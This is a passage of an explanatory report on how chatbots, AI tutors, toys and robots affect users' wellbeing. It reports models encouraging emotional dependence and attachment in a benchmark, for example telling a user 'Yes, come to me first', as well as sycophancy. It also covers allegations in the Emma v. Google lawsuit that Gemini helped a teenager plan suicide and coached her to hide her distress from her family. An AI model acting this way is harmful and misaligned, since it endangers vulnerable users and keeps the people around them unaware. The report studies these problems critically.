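Another model scored every reply from 0 to 3. A score of 0 means the bot maintained a boundary, 1 means the reply was neutral, 2 mildly encouraging and 3 actively encouraging. The table gives averages across all conversations, including the control set.

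| Model | Accepting that it is like a person | Encouraging attachment | Encouraging dependence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
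| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Grok Fast (older version) | 0.83 | 1.14 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Some conversations went further than these averages suggest. When the simulated user escalated in all three ways, Gemini 3 Flash and both Grok models averaged more than 1.5 by the twelfth exchange, while both Claude models stayed below 0.5. One Grok model told a user who was relying on it for decisions, "Yes, come to me first". In a longer trial run of 36 exchanges, another called the user "my beloved". Compared with the control set, the combined pressure significantly raised the overall scores of all the models except the two Claude models.

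Models from the same company scored much more alike than models of similar size from different companies. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that how a company trains its models matters more than their size. If they are right, developers could reduce the problem without making their models less capable. The study covered only two models from each of four companies, so their conclusion is a reasonable guess that needs more testing.

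The scoring is the study's weakest part. The main judge was Claude Sonnet 4, which also played the users, so it might have favoured other Claude models. A second judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the eight models in almost the same order, which makes serious favouritism unlikely. But with Claude as judge, the highest score was seven times the lowest, and with GPT-5.2 it was only 2.4 times. The two judges also disagreed on whether many of the increases were real. No human scored the replies, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

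The benchmark also leaves out some of the people and products of most concern. Its simulated users included no children, and it tested only models that consumers could use for free in April 2026, none of which was a dedicated companion such as Replika. A low score also doesn't prove that a bot is good for its users. A widower whose bot is emotionally distant might phone his daughter instead, or he might download a warmer bot.

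### Can users choose for themselves?

Developers can reply that people want warmth, as users' protests over the loss of GPT-4o suggest. The experiments on loneliness also support this reply, since a caring bot relieved loneliness much better than a formal one. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI aims for models that are "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic wants its models to have a warm relationship with users. Some companies also let users choose the tone, so someone who dislikes friendliness can switch to a more professional one.

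This is a good argument against making every bot cold, but it applies less well to flattery. It is much harder for users to tell whether a bot agrees too readily than whether it is chatty. The people in Cheng's experiments who called a flattering bot objective would have had no reason to change its settings. Companies can see the pattern across many users, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it made the model too sycophantic.

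Companies also have commercial reasons to prefer warmth. Briefly's *Chatbots Play With Your Emotions to Avoid Saying Goodbye* quotes De Freitas as saying that making a chatbot seem human has "all sorts of positive marketing consequences", including that users are more likely to do what it asks.

A tone chosen on the first day may not suit the user a month later, since the appeal of warm bots faded during the four-week trial. Most of the weekly users in Enock and Margetts's survey had never changed the tone.

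## Does a voice, a face or a body change the effect on users?

Flattery and warmth both affect users even in plain text. Adding a voice, a face or a body seems mostly to strengthen people's reactions to what a bot says, though few experiments have varied the body while keeping the bot the same. Robots are a partial exception, because some lonely older people take comfort in ones that barely talk. The most troubling observations are of talking toys, which expose children to chatbot mistakes they are too young to recognise.

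### Hearing a bot instead of reading it

Speech carries pace, hesitation and changes of pitch that text leaves out, and listeners treat these as signs of a mind. In experiments published in 2016, the psychologists Juliana Schroeder and Nicholas Epley asked people to guess whether a human or a computer had written a script. People were more likely to guess a human when they heard the words spoken than when they read them. Seeing the speaker in a silent, subtitled video made no difference. The effect of speech disappeared when the voice lacked the usual variation in pace and pitch.

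A bot can sound more human without having more effect on wellbeing. In the four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, speaking to ChatGPT rather than typing made no significant difference to people's loneliness. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (Hamada and Gu, 2026) cites this result as a reason to study how human a bot sounds separately from how it affects wellbeing. Voice products have improved since the trial. GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, can listen while it speaks and cope with interruptions, so talking to it may feel more like a phone call.

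### The cat, the woman and the ball

An avatar gives users a facial expression to read, but a realistic face can also put people off. In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that almost-human figures seem eerier than obviously artificial ones, and he called this dip in comfort the uncanny valley. An animal's face may avoid the problem, since nobody expects it to look human.

*Human-like, Animal-like, or Object-like* (Zhang, Wang and Peng, 2026) compared three virtual doctors: a woman, a cat and a ball with eyes and hands. All three ran on GPT-4 with the same instructions to be warm but professional. Forty-two Chinese university students each talked to every doctor about stress and coping for about 10 minutes, then about anything they liked for another 5 to 10. An eye tracker recorded where they looked, and a chest strap recorded their heartbeat.

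| Measure | Cat | Woman | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional resonance (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 2.90 | 2.68 |
| Competence (1 to 5) | 3.41 | 3.06 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 2.88 | 2.61 |
| Share of looking time spent on the face rather than the text | 58% | 51% | 31% |

The students clearly preferred the cat, but changes in their mood did not differ significantly between the three doctors. The gaps between heartbeats usually vary more when someone is relaxed, and by this measure the students were calmest after talking to the cat. But breathing and speaking also affect heart rhythm, so this is weaker evidence of comfort than a change in how the students said they felt would be.

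Students even rated the cat the most competent doctor, although the same model wrote every doctor's advice. They may have liked the cat's appearance and rated its other qualities more generously as a result. The experiment had no doctor without an avatar, so it can't show whether having a face helps. A cat drawn differently might also have scored lower. But the experiment suggests that a company could make a bot much more likeable by redrawing it, without making its users feel any better.

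### Thirty years of animated tutors

Education researchers have tested visible characters far more often. A pedagogical agent is an on-screen character that teaches or encourages a learner, such as a cartoon guide who points to parts of a diagram. The character might make a lesson feel social, so that pupils try harder, as they might for a teacher, but it might also distract them from the diagram.

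*Designing and Learning With Pedagogical Agents* draws on 17 earlier reviews and finds that on-screen tutors have small benefits, on average, for learning and motivation, but it finds no dependable rules for designing them. *Effectiveness of multimedia pedagogical agents* pools 32 results from 2,104 people and puts the benefit for learning at 0.20 standard deviations. Two-dimensional characters tended to help more than three-dimensional ones (0.38 against 0.11), and whether the character moved or spoke appeared to make no difference.

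The benefit may be larger for school pupils. *Pedagogical agent design for K-12 education* (Zhang, Jaldi and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis that found gains of 0.42 standard deviations for learning and 0.48 for motivation. The learning gain would move a pupil in the middle of a group of 100 up about 16 places. The published version, *Virtual Characters Help K–12 Students Learn and Improve Motivation* (2025), has the same conclusion in its title.

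These figures compare lessons with and without a character, and a character often provides hints or encouragement as well as a face. Schroeder and Adesope concluded in *A Systematic Review of Pedagogical Agents' Persona, Motivation, and Cognitive Load Implications* (2014) that learners may not need to see the agent to get the emotional benefits. *Affect in embodied pedagogical agents* (2015) reports a moderate correlation (0.35) between an agent's use of emotion and students' motivation, which was stronger than the effects an earlier meta-analysis had found for the agent's level of embodiment.

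Pupils also don't always learn most from the characters they like best. Zhang, Jaldi and colleagues describe one experiment in which an enthusiastic agent helped learners whose mental load was not too heavy, while those under heavy load did better with a neutral agent.

Most of this research used scripted characters and measured learning, so it provides little evidence about whether a child would become attached to an animated tutor that can talk about anything. Some rules on school software now discourage avatars as a precaution against such attachment, though the evidence doesn't yet show that avatars cause dependence.

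### A companion in the room

Augmented reality overlays digital images on the user's real surroundings, usually through a phone camera or glasses, so a companion can appear to sit on the user's sofa. If this sense of shared space makes people feel closer to the bot, it could increase both the comfort they get from it and the time they spend away from other people.

Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria tested this idea in a 2026 study in *Psychology & Marketing*. They began with public comments about Replika, many from users who said it had lifted their mood. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, quotes one who was "hardly left with any time to talk to my friends".

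The team then ran two experiments, which Petrova (2026) also describes in *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties*. In the first, 167 university students imagined feeling lonely and chatting with a digital friend. Half read about a bot that responded with empathy, and half about one that gave generic replies. They rated how close they felt to the bot and how they expected it to affect their psychological wellbeing, such as happiness and sense of purpose, and their social wellbeing, meaning their connection with people offline. Those who read about the empathetic bot expected to feel better but to be less connected to other people. Closeness to the bot statistically explained both results.

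The second experiment divided 350 students into four groups, each with either an empathetic or a generic bot, in either text or augmented reality. Students in the augmented reality groups watched a video demonstration and imagined the bot sitting beside them. When the bot was empathetic, augmented reality increased the closeness students reported, the gain they expected in psychological wellbeing and the loss they expected in social wellbeing.

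The students were therefore only predicting damage to relationships. They did not talk to a bot in either experiment, and the researchers did not track whether anyone saw less of their friends. Students who had heard that chatbots isolate people might well predict that a more vivid one would isolate them more. Petrova acknowledges that the scenarios were hypothetical, but the headline about destroying social ties suggests a change in behaviour that nobody observed. When researchers followed real users of Character.AI, bot use was linked to less time with people and, through that, to lower wellbeing, but this indirect link was very small.

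Chen, Zhan and Jin (2026), in *If I Can See You*, asked people who had an AI companion what they would want if it had a body. The 17 participants came from Reddit, and five described the relationship as romantic. For three weeks, participants kept a photo diary of everyday moments when they talked to their companion or could imagine doing so. The researchers edited most of the photos to show how the companion might look through mixed-reality glasses, then interviewed each person about the edited photos.

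Nearly all participants liked the idea of having someone nearby, and some wanted to hold the companion's hand or pat its shoulder. One woman wanted hers to have a non-human body, a ball of blue flame that pulsed as it talked. But they also expected a visible companion to get in the way while they cooked, drove or studied. A woman who was happy to text her companion from the bath did not want to see it in the bathroom, and said she would be scared if it came up to her silently.

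A body could weaken some bonds. One man in a romantic relationship with his Replika companion said that a fixed appearance would limit his imagination, whereas a voice left him free to picture whoever he liked. Participants also thought that users might depend more on a companion that felt more present, and share more sensitive information with it. None of them had tried the glasses, so the interviews are better evidence of people's hopes and fears than of the glasses' effects.

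### Toys that misread small children

A soft toy adds touch, since a child can hug it and take it to bed. The child may also already be used to treating other toys as friends. In March 2026, researchers at the University of Cambridge published observations of 14 young children playing with Gabbo, a soft toy made by Curio Interactive that talks using generative AI. According to the university's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, children hugged and kissed Gabbo and told it they loved it, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, cautioned that this might simply show how vivid children's imaginations are.

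Gabbo responded badly to some of the feelings that children expressed:

- A three-year-old told it, "I'm sad." The toy misheard, called itself "a happy little bot" and suggested they keep the fun going.
- A five-year-old told it, "I love you." The toy replied with a reminder to "please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided".

Gabbo was also poor at pretend play. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. It sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's, and several children became visibly frustrated when it didn't seem to be listening.

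The same software in a plain plastic speaker would probably have made the same mistakes. The soft body matters because it is made for children too young to type, and because a child who has just hugged a toy may expect it to comfort them. Goodacre is concerned that children will tell the toy how they feel instead of telling an adult, and won't get comfort from either. This concern is reasonable, but short filmed play sessions can't show whether it happens at home. With 14 children and one toy, the study can establish that these failures occur, but not how common they are or whether they do lasting harm.

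The benefits for language are just as uncertain. Most of the parents and educators thought that AI toys could help children learn to communicate, but the researchers did not measure any child's language. In *Calls for safety standards in AI toys and a growing digital divide*, the Childhood Trust, which supported the research, lists language support among the report's findings, which makes this opinion sound like a measured result. *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* found only seven relevant studies of toys for children aged five and under, and little or no evidence about how the toys affect development or mental health.

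The Cambridge team wants regulators to limit how far toys encourage children to befriend or confide in them. It also recommends safety labels, clearer privacy policies and tighter control over which companies can build toys on AI models. It advises manufacturers to test toys with children and consult safeguarding specialists before selling them, and parents to keep the toys in shared rooms and join in the play. Having a parent there would also give a sad child an adult to turn to.

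### Robots for lonely older people

Robots have the most encouraging results. *Wired for companionship* (2025), a meta-analysis of 19 studies of older people, found that loneliness fell by 0.59 standard deviations on average. Many of those studies had no control group, but the eight that did also showed a statistically significant reduction, of 0.88 standard deviations.

That larger figure is an average, and the true effect seems to vary between the controlled studies by about one standard deviation, which is more than the average benefit. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one robot programme in five would bring no benefit or make people lonelier.

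Recent studies are similarly mixed. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (2026) describes a two-month study of 60 older adults living alone, in which the 30 with an AI care robot improved more on loneliness, isolation and depression than the 30 without one. In interviews, those with the robot talked about companionship but also getting back into a routine. Some users of another robot, Hyodol, became slightly less lonely, but the change was not statistically significant. People in London and Osaka who discussed a robot that used a language model liked the idea of company, but had doubts about its slow replies and shallow conversation and worried that it might replace human contact.

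Conversation may not be the main reason companion robots ease loneliness. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* counts three randomised trials of robots for loneliness in care facilities. In one, Marian Banks and colleagues arranged weekly visits to residents from either a living dog or AIBO, Sony's robot dog. Residents in both groups became less lonely than those who had no visits, and the robot helped about as much as the dog. AIBO could not hold a conversation, so the benefit must have come from something else, perhaps its lifelike movement or just the break in a dull week.

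Some robots also connect their owners with other people. In *Effect of social robots in reducing loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, Murayama and Takase (2025) tested BOCCO emo, a small talking robot, with 73 lonely people in and around Tokyo. The robot helps its owner talk to human operators and family members, so a widow who feels better after a month with it may mainly have enjoyed hearing more from her son.

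### A stronger dose of the same conversation

For bots that run on language models, the evidence suggests that a voice, face or body amplifies the bot's existing effects rather than adding a separate risk. In Gupta's second experiment, augmented reality increased the good and bad effects that students already expected from an empathetic bot. With animated tutors, the emotion a character expresses seems to matter more than its body. If a face does amplify a bot's effects, it would make a flattering companion more persuasive, but it could also help a bot persuade its user to phone a friend.

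The evidence on whether a body changes the effect on users is still indirect, because companion studies rarely change the body alone. Hamada and Gu have built software that places an avatar beside an ordinary commercial voice service and moves its mouth in time with the sound. Researchers can use it to vary only the avatar, by randomly assigning people to a moving one, a still one or none. People may speak differently to a face, which would change the bot's replies, so the comparison would measure the avatar's total effect on the conversation. Hamada and Gu have not yet tested the software on users.

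Physical robots are the main reason to doubt that a body only amplifies a chatbot's effect on users. Hamada and Gu note that a Buddhist priest in Japan held memorial services for nearly 900 AIBO robot dogs that nobody could repair. The owners had evidently become attached to the dogs, which had no language model. Toys and robots can also reach people who would never open a chat app, including toddlers and some people with dementia. A model that passed safety tests as a text chatbot for adults therefore needs testing again before a company puts it in a toy.

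## What happens when students confide in AI tutors and school software?

Many students talk to chatbots about their worries as well as their homework, and those who do tend to report worse mental health than those who don't. It isn't clear whether the chatbots contribute to this. The evidence on AI tutors is much weaker than the evidence on AI companions, because surveys rarely separate tutors from other chatbots.

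### How a study tool becomes a confidant

Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas, uses ChatGPT and Gemini to understand his lessons and practise for tests. He told NPR (*Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, 2026) that he had been so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK and his grades would still be fine.

He already used the chatbot for schoolwork, so he didn't have to look for a confidant. Talking about trouble with schoolwork also easily leads students to talk about themselves. A student who writes that she can't balance an equation may add that she is stupid, and then that her parents will be ashamed of her. If a tutor asks what she finds difficult, which is good teaching, she could honestly answer with any of the three.

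Privacy makes it easier for students to confide in an AI tutor. A student can type to it in bed at midnight, while a teacher who hears the same confession will also mark her work and see her in class the next morning. Jianshan Cheng (2026) suggests in *Can Large Language Models Support University Counseling?* that students may also worry that a counsellor will find their problem too trivial. Some students prefer AI for help with schoolwork as well. *Hand in Hand*, a report by Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025) for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, found that 38% of high school students would rather work with AI than with a teacher when they don't understand something.

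Other students feel they have nobody to tell. The Jed Foundation, an American suicide prevention charity, and the research firm Surgo Health surveyed more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24. Of the 12% who had used generative AI for their mental health, 65% said it was because they had no one they trusted to confide in, and 69% used tools designed for something else. These percentages are rough because they come from only about 160 people. Young people were two to three times as likely to have turned to AI if their caregivers hadn't supported them when they asked for help, or if they didn't know they could get professional help. A bot still may not be the best option for these students, since texting another student did more to reduce loneliness in the British Columbia trial.

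A chatbot will reassure an anxious student as often as she asks, which can be a drawback. Psychologists have long observed that reassurance relieves anxious people only briefly, so some ask for it repeatedly. Seeking reassurance hardly matters during one nervous week, but a student who does it before every test may never learn that she can cope without it.

### How many students do it

Estimates vary widely. The Jed Foundation's *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026) describes a second, larger survey of American middle and high school students. Nelson Voice's *Study of nearly 40,000 Ontario students found that about 1 in 5* reports Canadian figures from the University of Ottawa.

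| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Jed Foundation and Surgo Health | Over 1,300 Americans aged 13 to 24 | Used generative AI for their mental health | 12% |
| University of Ottawa, reported by Nelson Voice | 39,761 Ontario students in Grades 4 to 12 | Asked a chatbot for help with feelings or advice about relationships | 21% |
| Laird and colleagues | 1,030 US students in Grades 9 to 12 | They or a friend got mental health support from AI | 42% |
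| The Jed Foundation | Over 5,500 US middle and high school students | Use AI when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed | Over 50% |

The highest figure includes more than emotional support. McKenzie Craig, a 17-year-old in Massachusetts, told NPR that when she feels overwhelmed she asks a chatbot to help her put her tasks in order. She would presumably count as someone who uses AI when overwhelmed, though she is asking for a plan rather than comfort.

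The 42% in the survey by Laird and colleagues includes students who have never confided in a bot but know someone who has. Suppose that 12% of teenagers get emotional support from chatbots, as McClain and colleagues found, and that each student knows about their own habits and those of three friends. If the four behave independently, the chance that at least one of them uses a bot this way is:

1 − 0.88⁴ ≈ 0.40

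A survey question about "you or a friend" could therefore produce a figure near 42% even if only about one student in eight did it. Friends tend to have similar habits, which would lower the figure somewhat, but the two surveys don't necessarily conflict. The same caution applies to the 42% who said they or a friend had used AI as a companion and to the 19% who reported a romantic relationship with it.

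Laird and colleagues also found that 31% of students who talked to AI for personal reasons did so with a device, tool or piece of software from their school. Schools therefore provide some of the technology for these conversations, whether or not they mean to. The figure doesn't show how many students confide in an AI tutor, because it also counts those who open ChatGPT on a school laptop.

About six in ten students who said their school used AI in many ways reported that they or a friend had turned to AI for mental health support, friendship or escape, compared with about a quarter of students whose schools used it little. The first group were also much more likely to have heard of a deepfake, a realistic fake image, video or recording, of someone at their school (61% against 16%). Classroom use might make it seem normal to talk to a chatbot, but a tool such as a mathematics tutor is unlikely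 to have caused the difference in deepfake reports. Some students probably use more technology, or notice more of what happens with it, and so report more of everything.

Disabled students may need particular attention. Half of those with a formal plan for special education or other support at school had conversations with AI at least once a week, compared with 30% of other students. Laird and colleagues did not establish why. Some may need more help with schoolwork, and others may find a chatbot easier to talk to than people.

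### Why unhappy students use AI more

In the larger Jed survey, students who used AI when distressed reported worse mental health and were more likely to have had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide. The Ontario students who asked chatbots about feelings or relationships were also more likely to have serious emotional problems, feel isolated and doubt that they mattered to others.

Part of this link comes from the questions, because students who are rarely sad have few chances to use AI when sad. Any group defined by using AI in distress will therefore contain more unhappy people than average. Students with a history of suicidal thoughts may also have had them before they ever used a chatbot. Kayla Anderson, who led the Jed research, told NPR that it's impossible to tell from the data whether the link reflects a selection effect or harm done by AI.

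Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data suggest children with worse mental health seek out AI, which may then make their problems worse. Folk and Dunn tentatively described a similar cycle in adults.

A better comparison would follow students who start out equally distressed, some of whom turn to a bot and some of whom don't. The choice of schools would still matter. The Jed Foundation (2026) recruited its students between October 2025 and April 2026 from 21 schools and districts already enrolled with the charity. Schools may well sign up because they are worried about their students, or because they already take mental health seriously, so their students may not be typical.

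### What attaches students to a study bot

The features that make AI companions appealing may also make study bots appealing. Lan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism on university students' use*, surveyed 538 undergraduates in Fujian, China, who used conversational AI for learning, most of them at least a few times a week. The students rated how human, warm and responsive the AI seemed, how attached they felt to it, and how much they trusted it.

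The table gives standardised coefficients. A coefficient of 0.51 means that, among students who rated the AI equally warm and responsive, those who saw it as one standard deviation more human-like were about half a standard deviation more attached to it.

| How students saw the AI | Link with attachment | Link with trust |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Warm | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Responsive | 0.13 | 0.28 |

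Attachment and trust were both associated with heavier use, attachment more strongly (0.46 against 0.31). The quick, accurate replies that a tutor needs seem to matter mainly for trust, while appearing human seems to matter more for attachment. If so, a developer could make a tutor useful without making it seem like a friend.

The survey can't establish this. Students answered all the questions at once, so those who used the AI most may have grown attached to it and come to see it as more human because they used it so much. Their answers about attachment and trust overlapped so heavily that the two scales barely passed the researchers' test of whether they measured different things. Students were recruited through links shared online, so the sample doesn't represent Chinese students in general.

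Lan and colleagues did not measure wellbeing either. They were mainly interested in what keeps students using AI, so they treat attachment largely as a success, although they warn that too much of it could blur the limits of the relationship. The four-week British trial gives a reason to take this warning seriously, since warm bots made people more attached without improving their emotional or social health.

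### Better marks and unknown wellbeing

Randomised trials of AI tutors could settle some of this. Three that appeared in 2026 attracted attention for their findings on learning. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* found that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with the company's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. *One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low, found that an online learning programme with an AI tutor produced small gains in 18 Tennessee middle schools, similar to the programme's gains without the tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, by Liu and colleagues, found that access to a tutor at an American university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

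These scores don't measure whether students became more or less lonely, or whether anyone became attached to the tutor. A boy could catch up in algebra while talking less to his friends, or fall behind because he spent his study time telling the tutor about a break-up. The largest gap in the evidence on tutors is the lack of clear results on wellbeing from experiments of this kind.

Adding a loneliness questionnaire to a trial would help only if students used the tutor in a way that could lead to attachment. Students in Tennessee seldom used it, and in Sierra Leone a teacher led the sessions, which probably left little privacy for confiding. A useful trial would include students who take the tutor home and use it alone for at least a term. Researchers would also ask them whom they talk to when something goes wrong, since a tutor could replace those conversations without immediately changing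 a loneliness score.

### Getting students to open up

The best experimental evidence on students confiding in AI comes from a counselling bot, not a tutor. Cheng recruited 388 students at three Chinese universities and randomly assigned 196 to talk for 10 to 15 minutes with a bot based on one of OpenAI's GPT models. The bot had instructions to acknowledge feelings, ask open questions, reflect back what students said and avoid diagnosing them. The other 192 students got standard information about mental health and a similar task without a conversation.

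Students who had talked to the bot were much more willing to disclose personal matters than the control group (d = 1.24). The typical student who had used it scored higher than about 89% of the control group. Students who had used the bot also reported a stronger "counselling alliance", meaning that they felt understood and saw the conversation as a joint effort. In Cheng's statistical model, this alliance accounted for a little over a third of the difference in willingness to disclose.

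The true effect is probably smaller. One question asked students whether they would share their concerns "with the agent", but the control group had not talked to one, and people are probably less willing to confide in a bot they have never used. The paper also describes a five-point scale but reports averages above five, so at least one detail of the scoring must be wrong. And the questionnaire measured what students said they would be willing to tell the bot, not what they told it or whether telling it helped.

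The experiment also tested whether students could recognise risk. They read short descriptions of people with mild, moderate and severe problems and judged how serious each case was. The bot group correctly identified 67% of the high-risk cases and the control group 65%. This task tested the students, not the bot, though Cheng treats the result as evidence that bots are weak at detecting crises. The result suggests that a friend who hears a worrying confession may well miss how serious it is.

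### When somebody needs to act

Putting a worry into words may be enough for everyday stress. A student who tells a bot she is homesick might feel better. But if she says that a relative is hurting her or that she wants to die, feeling heard doesn't make her safe. Someone has to see what she wrote, judge how urgent it is and reach her.

Students' greater willingness to disclose could even make this harder. A student who has told a bot may feel that he has told someone, and put off speaking to an adult. The Cambridge researchers had the same concern about young children and talking toys. If the student would otherwise have told nobody, the conversation may still be useful because it gives a tutor or a school a chance to notice, though that chance is worth little if the software passes nothing on.

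Schools often aren't ready to respond. Only 11% of the teachers surveyed by Laird and colleagues had received training on what to do if they suspected that AI was harming a student's wellbeing. Alerts also take time to check. In a hypothetical school of 1,000 students, ten of whom are at serious risk in a given month, software that caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged 2% of the other students would produce about 29 alerts, 20 of them false. Staff would have to look into all of them, some at night or over a weekend. If the software were set to produce fewer false alerts, staff would have less to check, but it would probably miss more of the ten students at risk.

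Cheng proposes that a bot hold the first conversation and ask clarifying questions, and that a trained counsellor take over at any sign of self-harm or other serious danger. In the experiment, any response that suggested severe distress or immediate risk ended the session and brought up information about where to get help. Cheng also excluded students who reported an acute crisis beforehand and directed them to professionals. The results are therefore little evidence of how such a bot would work for the students who most need to be handed over to a counsellor.

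### Emma v. Google

A lawsuit filed in November 2026 concerns a student who, her parents say, confided in an AI on a school computer for months before any adult knew. The claims below are allegations taken from her family's lawyers, in EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), and from an AFP report, The New Indian Express' *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026).

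Emma, as the complaint calls her, was a 13-year-old in North Carolina with excellent grades and no history of mental illness. Her school had blocked ChatGPT and the Gemini app on its Chromebooks but not Google's search engine, which included AI Mode, a feature that uses Gemini to hold a conversation about a search. The family says that the AI first appeared in response to an ordinary search and that Emma hadn't looked for a chatbot.

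She began using Gemini heavily in December 2025, and by March was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it, often late into the night. According to the complaint, Gemini convinced her that she had several severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and funeral, and coached her to hide her distress from her family. At one point she asked it how to stop her "addiction" to asking AI questions.

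The lawyers say that Gemini never alerted the school or Emma's parents. Separate monitoring software flagged a document titled "Funeral" on 17 March. AFP reported that the school then notified her parents. The lawyers say instead that the alert went to a counsellor who had left the school nine months earlier but still received messages because someone had set up the software wrongly, and that this former counsellor contacted the family. Emma's mother logged in to her daughter's account and saw her writing a farewell letter, and Emma's father intervened.

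Google told AFP that it was reviewing the claims and took them very seriously. It argues that AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and blocks attempts to bypass them. A lawyer for the family replied that Emma had been able to go back "over and over and over again". In the week of the lawsuit, Google announced that it would turn off some AI tools for students by default, but AFP reported that these did not include the AI features in search.

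The parents' claims include defective design, negligence, failure to warn and a violation of California's companion chatbot law. They filed the case in state court in Santa Clara County, and it has since moved to federal court in California, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. The family also alleges that Google makes chat records available to ordinary customers but hides them on student accounts, which would prevent schools and parents from seeing what children are discussing.

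Even if Google disputes what Gemini wrote, the reported setup shows how easily a school can lose track of its own software. Staff had apparently tried to keep students away from chatbots by blocking the best-known apps, but a similar service was available through search. The alert came from a system that monitored documents, which might have missed a student who never wrote one. If the lawyers are right, it reached the family only because a counsellor who no longer worked at the school chose to act on it.

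### Should a tutor respond to feelings?

Good human teachers notice when a student is about to give up. Emotion-aware tutoring software is meant to do the same by estimating how a learner feels and adjusting its teaching. Sidney D'Mello and Art Graesser, who helped develop the idea, argue that confusion can help people learn if they work through it. If they stay stuck, confusion tends to become frustration and then boredom. A tutor that detects in time that a student is stuck can offer a hint or an easier step.

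In 2010 D'Mello, Graesser and colleagues compared two versions of AutoTutor, a program that taught computer literacy through conversation. One version used students' facial expressions, posture and answers to detect boredom, confusion and frustration, and responded with encouragement, for example by blaming the difficulty of the material instead of the student. Students who knew little about the subject learned more from this version than from the ordinary one, mainly in their second session. Those who already knew more did not benefit.

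Feelings also affect how much attention a student has left for the work. In *Chatting with an LLM-based AI elicits affective and cognitive processes in education*, Spangenberger, Reuth and colleagues (2026) note that stress takes up working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. They distinguish a bot that uses the language of highly empathetic people, with more talk of sadness and of itself, from one that uses the hopeful, sociable language of highly compassionate people. They expected the empathetic bot to cause more distress and so interfere with learning. If they are right, a tutor that echoes a student's despair could worsen both her mood and her work, even if it sounds caring.

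The opposing view is that a tutor should stay on the task and refer a distressed student to a person. Davies's *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* describes England's product standards for school technology, which take a similar approach: tools should detect signs of distress and direct students to human help. One argument for this is that warmth can damage the teaching. Ibrahim and colleagues found that models trained to be warm made more mistakes when a user was sad or suggested a wrong answer. A struggling student is often sad and often suggests wrong answers, and a tutor that agrees with her to spare her feelings fails to teach her. Another argument is that a student who feels close to a tutor may find it harder to stop using it when the course ends, or may prefer it to a less patient teacher.

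The research on emotion-aware tutoring doesn't resolve these objections, because it mostly concerns students' feelings about their schoolwork. Telling a frustrated boy that many people find fractions hard, then giving him a smaller problem, is compatible with both views. The AutoTutor experiment supports that kind of brief response, at least for beginners, but not discussing his parents' divorce with him every evening. The case for involving a person is stronger with problems like that, since a school has adults who know him and a duty to look after him.

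Passing on a student's distress can also do harm. If students learn that a tutor reports what they say, some will stop confiding in it and instead use a companion app that nobody at school can see. Those who turned to AI because they trusted no one are perhaps the least likely to welcome a call to their parents, and the call could endanger a child whose parents are the problem. An abrupt referral can also feel like a rejection. A girl who writes that she can't go on and receives a phone number followed by the next algebra question may conclude that nobody wants to hear about it.

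School counsellors deal with a similar problem by explaining at the first meeting what they will keep private and what they must pass on. An AI tutor could do the same before a student says anything personal, and name the staff member who would receive an alert. It could respond to a serious disclosure with a few kind sentences, ask whether the student is safe and stay in the conversation while it puts them in touch with someone. If nobody at the school reads alerts after four o'clock, students need to know that too, and they need the number of a crisis line that is open all night.

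## What is known about emotional support from customer service bots?

Very little is known about whether customer service bots affect people's wellbeing. Researchers mostly ask customers how satisfied they were and whether they would use the company again, and the few who have measured anger or distress looked only at single encounters. The clearest risk is that a customer in serious difficulty may get a sympathetic reply but no help.

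### What researchers have measured

Satisfaction is a poor measure of wellbeing, since a customer can be pleased with how quickly a bot answered and still lie awake worrying about debt. Some researchers, including Saavedra, Chocarro and colleagues, now aim to include consumer wellbeing among the outcomes they study.

Kuanr, Moharana and colleagues (2025) measured psychological distress in *When Chatbots Cause Trouble*. In the first of their three experiments, 286 business students looked at pictures of a chat in which they failed to get a restaurant table. Their desire to avoid the restaurant in future was strongest when a plain bot had let them down (5.95 on a seven-point scale), weaker after a human-like bot (5.62) and weakest after a person (5.31). The researchers conclude from later work in the paper that distress helps to explain such reactions. But reactions to an imagined restaurant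 booking are weak evidence of how people feel when they have a serious problem, such as being unable to pay the rent.

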